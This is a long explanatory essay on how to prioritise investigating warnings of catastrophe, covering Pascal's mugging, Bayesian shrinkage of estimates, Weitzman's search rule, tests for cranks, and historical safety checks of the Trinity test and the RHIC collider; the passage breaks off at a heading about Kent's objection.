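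A few days later, a colleague shows the listener some simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. The listener rejects the equations because they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people and that people alive today could affect whether this happens. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the *Harry Potter* word for people without magic.

A Muggle would also never have a reason to investigate. A survey was useless to the town council if it could not change the council's decision, and no survey could change a Muggle's mind if the claimed stakes are large enough. The penalty would protect people from cranks, but it would also prevent anyone else from convincing them of such a claim.

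One reply is that the penalty is only this severe for absurdly large numbers. Yudkowsky supposes that the universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its future depends on the 10¹¹ or so humans who have lived. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, as much information as the results of 226 coin tosses. Looking around a room on Earth provides more than that, assuming few beings elsewhere have the same experience. The penalty therefore needn't stop anyone from taking a real threat to humanity seriously.

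Another reply is that the Muggle should multiply the probability by the N lives at stake before refusing. If the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, the credence rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and paying saves a billion lives on average. This average would be the same if the mugger had promised to save more lives, because it depends only on the strength of the evidence. An answer to the crank objection should have this result. Yudkowsky still finds the reply suspicious, since the Muggle would hand over the money while almost certain that it would do no good.

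Yudkowsky prefers to question the prior. Someone who gave a claim a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then saw evidence favouring it by 10¹⁰ to 1 shouldn't settle on 10⁻⁹⁰. They should conclude that their original figure was probably wrong, because people with sensible priors almost never see such strong evidence for something so improbable. To exploit this, the mugger has to produce a gap in the sky, since asking the listener to imagine one isn't enough. Yudkowsky concedes that revising the prior in this way is logically inconsistent, but thinks minds with limited computing power have to accept that.

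This last reply is the most useful for deciding what to investigate, because it lets people dismiss bare assertions and still change their minds. But it leaves open how much evidence should make someone reconsider. Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, suggests finding a person's actual prior by imagining a magical coin that always lands heads if the claim is true and is otherwise fair. A scientist who would start to believe the stranger after 40 heads in a row can't have begun with a credence much below one in a trillion.

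Kaas also notes that anyone unsure about Hanson's reasoning still faces the original problem, much as a small credence in recklessness was enough to make a person reckless.

### Shrinking rough estimates

Another approach is to ask how reliable the estimate of the stakes is. In *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell argues that people should treat estimates of how much good an action will do the way the website BeerAdvocate treats beer ratings. BeerAdvocate ranks beers as if each had ten average reviews, with a score of 3.66 out of 5, in addition to its real ones. A beer with a single five-star review therefore scores about 3.8, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores about 4.9.

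In his model, the prior for an action's value is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone then estimates the value at X, with a normally distributed error. Under Bayes' rule, the best guess is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. If the error has a standard deviation of half of X, its variance is 0.25X², and:

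adjusted estimate = X/(1 + 0.25X²)

An estimate of 2 shrinks to 1, the highest value the formula can give, and estimates above 2 shrink to progressively lower values. An estimate of 10 has an error variance of 25, so it gets a twenty-sixth of the weight and shrinks to about 0.38. An estimate of 100 shrinks to 0.04.

Karnofsky contrasts his model with the usual attempt at caution, in which people assume that an estimate has a 99.99 per cent chance of being worthless. A claim of X then still has an expected value of 0.0001X, which the mugger can make as large as he likes by raising X. In Karnofsky's model, a larger claim also has a larger error, and the discount grows faster than the claim.

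The conclusion depends on that assumption. If the error had a standard deviation of 1 however large the claim was, the adjusted estimate would be X/2, and exaggerating the claim would always raise it. Assuming a larger error for a larger claim is reasonable when someone has multiplied several guesses together, but less so when the stakes are large for a simple reason, such as the number of people living below a dam.

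### Why heavy tails weaken the discount

Karnofsky's result also depends heavily on his use of a normal prior. In his model, a value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a value of 0 before anyone makes an estimate. Kaas argues that this prior rules out large effects in advance and that history contradicts it. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who points out that vaccinations in poor countries seem to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving spending in rich ones. Under a normal prior, such a gap would be almost impossible.

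Many quantities have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that the prior probability of a value above X is proportional to X^−1.5, and that estimates are right to within a factor of 2.7 about two times in three and are as likely to be double the true value as half of it. For large X, Bayes' rule then gives an adjusted estimate of about 0.37X. An estimate of 100 shrinks to 37 and one of 10,000 to 3,700, so exaggerating a claim again raises the adjusted estimate, even though the prior probability falls faster than the stakes rise.

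This happens because the model assumes that the estimator is always roughly right. A stranger's figure may be unrelated to the truth, as in an example from Kaas. An invention returns 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, or 100 with a probability of one in 10,000. An analyst gets the answer right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. If the analyst reports 100, the probability that this is correct rises only to about four in 10,000, and the expected return is about 0.54. But if the best possible return were 10,000 and just as likely as before, a report of 10,000 would make the expected return about 4.5. When estimates are this unreliable, a larger claimed return still raises the expected return unless its prior probability is lower.

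Karnofsky replied to such criticisms that most heavy-tailed priors would lead to the same broad conclusions. He thought the crucial question was whether the prior probability of having an effect of at least X falls faster than X rises, and that priors without this property have strange implications. Kaas answers that people can't choose a probability because they like the decisions it leads to, and that they need a reason to think it matches the world.

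He adds that evidence can overcome even a steep prior. With an exponent of 1.5, a charity a hundred times as effective as another is a thousand times as rare. But a traveller who meets a friend in a foreign city is soon certain who it is, even though the odds against the meeting may have been billions to one.

Kaas wrote this for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity working on AI risk that had an interest in the answer. Still, GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) acknowledges the difficulty with heavy tails. It reports medians because extremely heavy-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high averages, although expected value depends on averages.

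Karnofsky's discount remains a good reason to distrust a huge number reached by multiplying guesses, but it doesn't prove that huge numbers are false. Kaas warns that applying it can also mean counting the same doubt twice. If the colleague who wrote to the scientist about AI had already lowered an estimate because such warnings are usually wrong, the scientist shouldn't lower it again for the same reason.

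### When attention rewards exaggeration

People who choose claims by size will tend to choose exaggerated ones, even when everyone is honest. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. For example, if ten letters are all worthless and their authors' errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average.

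Dishonesty makes this worse. If readers give their attention to whoever predicts the most deaths, people who want attention will predict more deaths. GiveWell's post warns that if donors relied on raw estimates, charities would have every reason to say they worked on whatever had the highest estimate, and to withhold anything that might lower it.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people who have discovered a real threat to humanity write that everyone may die, but only 1 per cent of people with mistaken theories do. That warning then has a likelihood ratio of 90. If people with mistaken theories learn that the warning gets their letters read, and 90 per cent of them start to include it, the ratio falls to 1 and the warning is no longer evidence of a real threat.

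This gives a better reason than Baumann's for doubting larger claims. People who invent a catastrophe can choose any number, unlike people who report a real one. If people who invent catastrophes prefer large numbers, a large number is evidence that the claim was invented. The strength of this evidence depends on what writers think readers reward, so α varies by source. It could be above 1 for anonymous letters and close to 0 for reports by engineers who lose their licences if they exaggerate.

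Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much such messages can convey when the sender and the receiver want different things. In their best-known example, the sender knows a number, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, that could represent how serious a danger is. The receiver wants a response that matches the number exactly, and the sender wants one that is higher by a fixed amount, b.

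The sender can't be precisely honest here. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0.3 would report 0.3 + b, and the receiver would learn to discount it. Vague messages can still be informative. When b is 0.1, the most informative arrangement is for the sender to say "low" for anything below 0.3 and "high" for anything above it. The receiver responds to these messages at 0.15 and 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so nobody gains by lying. When b is 0.25 or more, no message is informative, and the receiver should ignore them all.

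The colleague who wants the scientist to worry slightly more than the evidence warrants is like the sender with a small b. The scientist can trust the colleague to distinguish a serious danger from a trivial one, but not to say exactly how serious it is. The stranger wants as much attention as possible however serious the danger really is, so his claim that everyone will die gives the scientist no information.

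### What makes a warning worth more

A warning is better evidence if the speaker would have lost more by giving it falsely. Suppose a seismologist reads any letter that comes with a £1,000 deposit, and returns the money if the theory passes a first check. A writer whose theory has a 50 per cent chance of passing expects to lose £500, and one whose theory has a 1 per cent chance expects to lose £990. If a reading is worth £700 to each writer, only the one with the better theory should pay.

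The deposit sorts people by what they believe, though, and many cranks are sincere. The stranger may be sure that his theory will survive, and filling forty pages with calculations has already cost him a great deal. A sacrifice can show that a writer isn't lying without showing that the writer is right. (AI companies that warn about their own products are harder to read, because the same warning might alarm customers or impress investors.)

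Bets have the same limitation, and nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on the end of the world. The seismologist can avoid this second problem by paying the stranger £100 now, on condition that he repays £200 if the crust is intact in ten years. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of doom expects to repay only £20 on average. If the stranger accepts, the seismologist learns only that he believes his theory. A refusal may mean that he doubts it, or just that he dislikes debt.

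Checkable predictions test the theory itself. Suppose the stranger's theory gives an 80 per cent chance of a particular pattern of tremors next month, and ordinary geology gives it a 1 per cent chance. If the tremors occur, the likelihood ratio is 80. If the scientist's initial credence in the theory was one in a billion, one success would raise it to only about one in 12 million, but three independent successes of this kind would raise it to about one in 2,000. This takes far less than an afternoon, because the scientist only has to file the letter and look at the seismograph later. The test doesn't work for someone who predicts nothing before the catastrophe.

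Independent sources also make a claim more credible. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. In his model, a single estimate of 10, with an error of 5, shrinks to 0.38. If 25 independent estimates also average 10, the variance of their average is 25 times smaller, and the adjusted value is 5. If 25 people repeat the same estimate, the adjusted value is still 0.38. Kaas points out that the strength of the evidence matters, not the number of sources, and that checking one step of an argument many times doesn't support the other steps. For example, if twenty seismologists agree that a split crust would kill everyone, their agreement doesn't make a split any more likely.

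### Stakes that other people can check

These remedies work best when the stakes follow from a mechanism that other people can examine. An engineer who says that a dam threatens 40,000 people can point to the volume of water, the slope of the valley and the houses downstream. Anyone with a map can check that figure, and could tell that a million was wrong. The mugger offers nothing to check his figure against. He could double it without changing anything else in his story, which is a good sign that the number isn't evidence of anything.

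The stranger's letter falls between the two. The stranger hasn't invented the number of deaths, but he lacks evidence for the resonance. Adding future generations to the count means the reader must also check how long humanity would otherwise survive. Even if the answer is plausible, it is no reason to think that the crust will split.

A detailed mechanism isn't enough either, since the forty pages are full of detail. Each extra step makes a theory less likely to be true, though it often makes it more convincing. Detail also gives a careful reader more places to find a mistake. A seismologist could start by checking the frequency of the supposed resonance, and might find an error on the first page that is enough to reject the theory.

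## How to choose among competing warnings when attention is limited

A seismologist may reject one letter because of an error on its first page, but still have nine more to read and other work to do. Each letter might deserve an hour on its own, but there may not be ten hours to spare. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to David Thorstad's book *Inquiry Under Bounds* lists some limits that all investigators work under, such as short lives and short attention spans. Thorstad thinks that what people ought to investigate depends on these limits. He points out that people tell each other not to look into a conspiracy theory because it would waste time, which is a criticism of how they spend their time, not how they treat evidence.

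### Weitzman's rule

Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves one version of this problem exactly. In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each of which contains an unknown prize and costs something to open. She can open them one at a time, in any order, and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize she finds.

To decide the order, Pandora gives each box an index, which Weitzman calls its reservation price. This is the prize she would need to have already for opening the box to be no better and no worse than stopping. Suppose a box costs c to open, and contains a prize V with probability p and otherwise nothing. If she already has a prize z, opening the box gains her V − z with probability p. She is indifferent when p(V − z) = c, so:

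index = V − c/p

She opens the box with the highest index first, and stops when her best prize is larger than every remaining index. If she starts with nothing, she never opens a box with a negative index, because opening it costs more than its average prize.

We can treat each letter on a scientist's desk as a box, where p is the chance that checking the letter will reveal a real danger the scientist can help avert, V is the value of averting that danger, and c is the time the check takes. Both V and c are in hours of the scientist's time.

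| Warning | p | V | c | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely but minor | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Unlikely but serious | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| A crank's letter | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 5 | −40,000 |

The scientist should check the unlikely but serious warning first and never read the crank's letter. Suppose the crank then writes again, claiming a hundred times as many victims. If p stays the same, the index rises to 950,000 and the scientist should read the letter first. If p falls by the same factor, to one in a million, the index is −4,000,000 and the letter stays unread. Competition from other letters doesn't resolve the crank objection by itself, because the scientist still has to decide how much more to doubt a larger claim.

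Weitzman's rule often puts long shots first. His example is an organisation looking for a cheaper way to make something. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. After costs and interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 on average and omega alone only 19.7. Yet an organisation that can develop one after the other should start with omega, because it then expects 56.3 instead of 55.9. It can still develop alpha if omega fails, and it doesn't have to pay for alpha if omega succeeds.

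Weitzman concludes that improbable options with high payoffs are "prime candidates for early investigation". This is good advice only for someone who can keep searching after a failure. He notes that an organisation able to develop only one process should choose alpha, the one worth more by itself, and that his rule can't determine which options to investigate when there is time for only some of them. A scientist with one free afternoon should likewise spend it on whichever warning is most worth investigating by itself.

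### When more than one warning matters

Pandora keeps only her best prize, so once she finds a large one she has no reason to look for small ones. This model fits a scientist who can devote a career to only one danger, but not a town council, which shouldn't ignore a gas leak because it has found a crack in the dam.

If the benefits of separate checks can be added together, the council should make every check whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. If it doesn't have time for all of them, it should start with those that have the highest expected benefit per hour, pV/c. This ranking can go slightly wrong if one long check would use up most of the time available. For the three warnings in the table, the benefits per hour are 5, 2 and 0.2, so the minor warning now comes first. The crank can still move to first place by exaggerating, since claiming a hundred times as many victims would raise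 his figure from 0.2 to 20.

He can't do this when the competing letters also predict human extinction. If V is the same for every letter, both rankings reduce to the probability of success divided by the effort the check takes. Weitzman notes that the same ratio gives the best order for searching for a lost object. Both the stranger and the colleague who warns about AI can count future generations among the victims. If an afternoon with the colleague's reading list is a thousand times more likely to help avert a real danger than an afternoon with the stranger's calculations, the scientist should read the list first, however many lives either of them mentions.

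Two other features of Weitzman's problem are unrealistic for warnings. His boxes are independent, whereas one check can bear on several letters. If five strangers all rely on the same mistaken figure for the stiffness of the Earth's core, looking up that figure deals with all five letters. Pandora also has to open a box before she can take what is in it. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) drops this requirement and finds that both the best order for opening boxes and the best time to stop can change. A council that lowers its reservoir without an inspection is taking an unopened box, and this leaves the engineer free to inspect another dam.

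### Tests for a serious warning

To use any of these rankings, the scientist needs a value for p, and estimating it can take longer than the check itself. As Economics from the Top Down's *How Do You Spot a Crank?* (2020) observes, the surest way to identify a crank is to master the subject and study the arguments on both sides, but nobody can do this for every subject. Several writers have therefore proposed quicker tests.

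The philosopher Henry Shue has one that doesn't require a precise probability. Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, argues that people must act promptly against a danger such as climate change if it meets three conditions:

- The possible loss is massive.
- Scientists understand the mechanism that would cause it, and can see the conditions for that mechanism accumulating.
- Preventing it would not cost too much.

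Shue calls the condition about the mechanism the "anti-paranoia requirement". He thinks that once a danger meets it, people should stop asking how probable the loss is, because a probability nobody can calculate isn't necessarily small.

The stranger's letter fails this test, since no seismologist recognises his resonance and no instrument has detected it growing, while a cracked dam in a wet winter passes. But Shue wrote his conditions to justify action, and they are too strict for a claim that someone only wants checked. If scientists understood the mechanism and could see the conditions for it accumulating, most of the investigation would already be done. The best candidates for investigation may be claims that only partly meet Shue's conditions. For example, when scientists understand a mechanism but haven't measured the conditions for it, an investigator knows what to measure.

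Shue's test also can't rank two dangers that both pass it. He does give one reason to put some ahead of others, since the last opportunity to prevent a disaster can come long before the disaster. He cites 2014 research that found the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet had become irreversible, though most of the collapse would probably take another two or three centuries. If two warnings are otherwise equal, people should first check the one that leaves less time to prevent the disaster.

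Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, pays more attention to the person giving the warning. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, he summarises *Warnings* (2017), which he wrote with R. P. Eddy. They studied "Cassandras", experts who correctly predicted a disaster but were ignored by the authorities, including a scientist who said that the New Orleans levees couldn't withstand a powerful hurricane. They used these cases to build the "Cassandra Coefficient", a checklist that covers the person, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. A promising Cassandra is a recognised expert who relies on data. Clarke and Eddy also look for reasons decision-makers might wrongly dismiss the warning, such as the lack of a similar disaster in the past.

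An expert's record affects how likely their warning is to be true. A lack of precedent helps explain why people might ignore a true warning, but it is just as common among false ones. The stranger's letter predicts something enormous and unprecedented that decision-makers would find hard to accept. This may mean that nobody else has checked the theory, but it doesn't make the theory more credible.

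Clarke and Eddy also drew their lessons mostly from warnings that came true. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) objects that thousands of competent people warn about particular companies, and that the correct warnings look too much like the mistaken ones. The reviewer, a professional investor, applied the checklist to the early warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. The Cassandra scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the issue and the critics low. The checklist would therefore have given a correct warning somewhat low priority. The result for several other warnings was "a firm 'maybe'".

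A fairer test includes warnings that turned out to be false. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book in which Allan Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health risks from 1948 to 1971, judging 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that came from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or campaigners. Heavily promoted warnings were as likely to be valid as the rest. Mazur's results support Clarke's preference for experts, but 31 cases are few, and the pattern has important exceptions. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* as a journalist and a citizen, not as a research scientist at an institution.

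It may be hard to find a feature that false alarms share. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting against a danger that didn't exist. They found only four clear false alarms, including the American response to swine flu in 1976 and the regulation of the sweetener saccharin, and these had little in common. In about a third of the cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Hansen and Tickner counted a false alarm only if regulators had acted on it, which excluded warnings such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, so their findings don't show that most warnings are true.

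### Comparing a claim with its rivals

In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2026) thinks people need at least three things before they let a huge expected value sway them: a lower bound on the probability, p; an upper bound on the impact, I; and a survey of other hypotheses for which p multiplied by I is as large or larger.

The lower bound stops people from pursuing a claim just because it can't be ruled out. The upper bound on I stops a claim from beating every rival just by alleging greater harm, though it may seem odd at first because anyone trying not to overlook a danger would want to know the least harm it could do. The survey then keeps the scientist from spending a year on the stranger's theory merely because the stranger's letter arrived first.

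Kent applies the test to an unusual claim of his own. He thinks there may be physics beyond quantum theory, that it might make computers much more powerful, and that humans may have only about thirty years to steer physics before AI takes over. If so, he would prefer humans to make the discovery while they are still designing AI systems. He gives 1 per cent credence to one route by which new physics would transform computing in the medium term. He says research would be justified even if his credences were a thousand times lower, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require a very large discount. He admits he has no definitive answers to the questions his test raises, including whether his hypothesis would still rank high after a careful comparison with other risks. It is reasonable for him to ask for research, because research could supply those answers.

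Multiplying a danger's probability by its impact is an incomplete way to decide what to investigate first, because it leaves out how long each check would take and whether the result could change what anyone does. A smaller danger that someone can check in ten minutes may deserve attention before a larger one that no available experiment could test.

### What a crank does with an idea

Kent concedes that his credences may seem high to many readers, but an unusual idea can still come from a careful thinker. In the 1960s the philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend argued that cranks differ from respectable thinkers in the work they do after adopting a theory, not in the theory's content. A respectable thinker learns what the difficulties are, takes objections seriously and tries the theory on cases that seem to favour its opponents. A crank defends the original idea and may not even admit there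 is a problem.

Clarke proposed a similar test at an event covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. He said that people with genuine warnings repeatedly give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. The scientist can use this test without understanding the whole theory, by taking a few minutes to send the stranger one clear objection. If the stranger corrects the calculation or explains why the objection fails, his next letter may be worth opening. If he sends the same forty pages again without answering the objection, the scientist has reason to expect the same from further correspondence.

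The test is more useful for deciding whether to keep engaging with a person than for deciding whether a theory is true. A stubborn, careless person can discover a real danger by chance, and a crank may answer every objection at length. If a theory looks promising but its author refuses to develop it, someone else could still develop it.

Feyerabend's view is part of a wider debate about when scientists should work on a theory they don't yet accept. Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that it can be rational to pursue a young approach that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even while accepting an older one that has solved more overall. Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer add that a theory worth pursuing needs some programme for dealing with its current faults. Will Fleisher distinguishes evidence that a theory is true from what he calls inquisitive reasons,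 which are reasons to think that working on it will help inquiry, for example because it is easy to test or suggests new experiments.

These accounts explain how an unusual claim can deserve work while remaining improbable. They also favour claims that make progress, so a scientist could compare the stranger's latest letter with the one he sent three years ago and see whether he has removed any errors or predicted anything new. But the accounts are mostly about theories that might increase scientific knowledge, so the council also needs to consider the stakes to explain why a dull hypothesis about a blocked spillway should come before a fascinating one about black holes.

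### Investigating in stages

A partial review is usually better than either investigating a warning fully or leaving it unread. Suppose a university department receives 200 warnings a year, one of which deserves to be taken seriously. Examining a warning fully takes twenty hours and always gives the right answer. A ten-minute look passes 90 per cent of serious warnings and 5 per cent of the others. Of the warnings that pass, a two-hour review by a specialist passes 90 per cent of the serious ones and 10 per cent of the others.

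| Policy | Hours per year | Chance of finding the serious warning |
|---|---|---|
| Examine every letter in full | 4,000 | 100% |
| Ten-minute look, then full examination | 250 | 90% |
| Ten-minute look, specialist review, then full examination | 91 | 81% |

The ten-minute look saves almost 94 per cent of the time and misses one serious warning in ten. The specialist's review saves most of the remaining time, but misses more. The more the department would lose by missing a serious warning, the more false ones it should let through the first stage.

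If a theory needs every one of its steps to be right, the quickest way to reject it is to start with the step most likely to be wrong per minute of checking. Suppose the stranger's resonance frequency takes ten minutes to check and has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong, while his model of the crust takes five hours and has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong. A seismologist who starts with the frequency will take 130 minutes on average to find an error or finish both checks. Starting with the crust would take 301 minutes on average, even though the crust model is more likely to be wrong.

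Alexandra Peláez, who discusses Thorstad's book in Syndicate, argues that an inquiry can be good or bad by its own standards even if it was a mistake to begin it. Someone who wastes a week on a conspiracy theory may still weigh the evidence well. Thorstad replies that her point may be compatible with his view. Conversely, a ten-minute look may be an excellent use of time without being a thorough investigation. Someone who stops there can reasonably put the letter aside, but shouldn't claim to have refuted it.

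Pettigrew's rule was to stop investigating when no feasible check would change the decision. A scientist with a pile of letters should also stop when the next hour would do more good on a different letter. It therefore makes sense to file a letter rather than reject it permanently. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that an index rule like Weitzman's still works for many searchers who learn about the remaining options as they go.

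The crank's letter in the first table had an index of −40,000. Suppose it predicts an unusual pattern of tremors that is eighty times more likely if the theory is true than if it is false, and the tremors occur. The value of p rises from 0.01 per cent to about 0.8 per cent, and the index rises to about 9,400, so the scientist should now read the letter before any of the others. Even without this evidence, the index would rise to 5,000 if new software cut the time needed to check the calculations from five hours to half an hour.

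### Sharing the work

A scientist who receives a letter warning of a catastrophe is rarely the only recipient. If a thousand scientists each spend four hours reading it, they use 4,000 hours. If one seismologist among them spends forty hours on it and publishes the result, and the others each spend ten minutes reading that, they use about 207 hours in total and probably get a better answer.

A public check also makes later checks less valuable on average. At the original stakes, and with a credence of 1 per cent that the old dam will fail, a perfect inspection is worth £49,000 to the council. Now suppose an engineer has already published a report, using a method that finds a fault in 95 per cent of failing dams and 5 per cent of sound ones. If the engineer found no fault, the council's credence falls to about 0.05 per cent, and a perfect inspection is worth only £2,600. If the engineer found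 a fault, the inspection is worth £84,000, because without it the council would pay to lower the reservoir, perhaps unnecessarily. Clean reports are much more common, so the average value of the later inspection falls to about £7,400.

The risk is that everyone leaves the first check to someone else. If each of a thousand scientists independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reading the letter, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody will. Clarke describes this problem at the credit-reporting company Equifax, where a data scientist warned repeatedly that hackers could get in, but responsibility for acting was spread among several people. He and Eddy want the United States to set up a National Warning Office to look for possible disasters that no other part of the government is addressing. Bayesian Investor thinks such an office would be cheap enough to try, but sees little evidence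 in their book that it would make much difference.

An office like this would at least make clear whose job it is to look, but its mistakes would affect everyone who relied on it. A second check guards against those mistakes only if it is independent of the first, as with repeated surveys of the dam. An engineer should publish the measurements and calculations along with the verdict, so that a colleague who suspects a mistake can check the doubtful step without repeating the whole inspection.

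## What happened when scientists checked catastrophic warnings

At least three times, physicists have checked whether one of their own experiments could destroy the world. The experiments were the 1945 atomic bomb test and two particle colliders, one in New York State and one near Geneva. Each warning involved a mechanism that specialists could analyse, and somebody had the power to cancel each experiment, so these warnings were much better candidates for investigation than the stranger's letter. All three experiments went ahead without the feared disaster. That doesn't prove the checks were good, because if there was never any danger, the experiments would have been just as safe after a careless check.

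### Setting fire to the atmosphere

In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion would heat the surrounding air and might spread the reaction around the planet. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how the fear spread among Teller's colleagues. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. They agreed that further experiments were needed.

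The physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure to ignite the air. But Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily the nuclei would react, so physicists could not rule out ignition before the Trinity test in July 1945. Bethe told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute," according to Nautilus. He also recalled that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets before the test on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

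Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in the Los Alamos report LA-602. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would heat the air with how fast hot air would lose energy as radiation, since a reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Even when they assumed that nitrogen was implausibly reactive, the losses were larger at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to a thin margin of about 1.6 above 100 billion degrees. But they explained in their summary, which appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that only bombs far larger than any then being considered could reach such temperatures. Even then, electrons would lose further energy to light and stop the reaction.

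*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, treats this as a caution that the project ignored at the Trinity test in 1945, but the report dates from 1946. His broader point still holds, because if the physicists still wanted better evidence a year after the test, they had even less evidence before it.

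Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, discusses a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a chance of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found nothing in LA-602 from which anyone could have calculated such a probability. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was "far, far too large".

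The investigation took some time from a few theorists who were already working on the bomb. It gave them a physical reason why the air wouldn't burn. Other physicists could check that reason by changing the assumptions, which they couldn't do with Compton's figure of three in a million.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this wasn't credible. He mentioned another possible danger, "strangelets", but said a disaster was "not plausible". As *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts, his comments set off a surge of press inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger,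 and they finished by the end of September.

A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks in ordinary nuclei. If it had a negative charge, it would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It might then capture electrons, become negative again and attract another nucleus, until it had consumed the Earth. In the revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, list four conditions for this to happen:

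- Strange matter is stable in large amounts.
- Small lumps of it last long enough to be dangerous.
- The collider can produce such a lump.
- The stable form has a negative charge.

They thought each was unlikely. Strangelets would be cold compared with the collisions, so producing one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A model they considered very generous gave one dangerous strangelet per 10⁴⁶ collisions. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, which made the chance of disaster about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

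The reviewers also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. Suppose these impacts have been equivalent to 2 × 10¹⁶ RHIC collisions. If each collision had a one in 2 × 10¹⁶ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet, the impacts should have produced about one by now, and a much higher chance would make the Moon's survival surprising. At a chance of one in 2 × 10¹⁶ per collision, RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would carry a total risk of 10⁻⁵.

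The result depends on which cosmic-ray collisions count as similar enough to those at RHIC. The table shows four possibilities and, for each, the expected number of deaths in a world of 6 billion people if the risk were as high as the bound.

| Nuclei and energy assumed necessary | Equivalent RHIC collisions on the Moon | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
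| Gold, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 | 6 billion |

If only gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy can create a strangelet, the Moon's survival provides no reassurance. Another difficulty is that a strangelet created on the Moon by a cosmic ray might be travelling so fast that it would break up, whereas one created in a collider could be almost at rest.

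Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this difficulty by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would collect in the gas that forms stars, and would eventually destroy the stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to happen often. They calculated a risk of less than 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's ten years, and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But their argument does not cover a strangelet that lasts long enough to be dangerous on Earth, yet decays before a star can form.

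### Kent's objection

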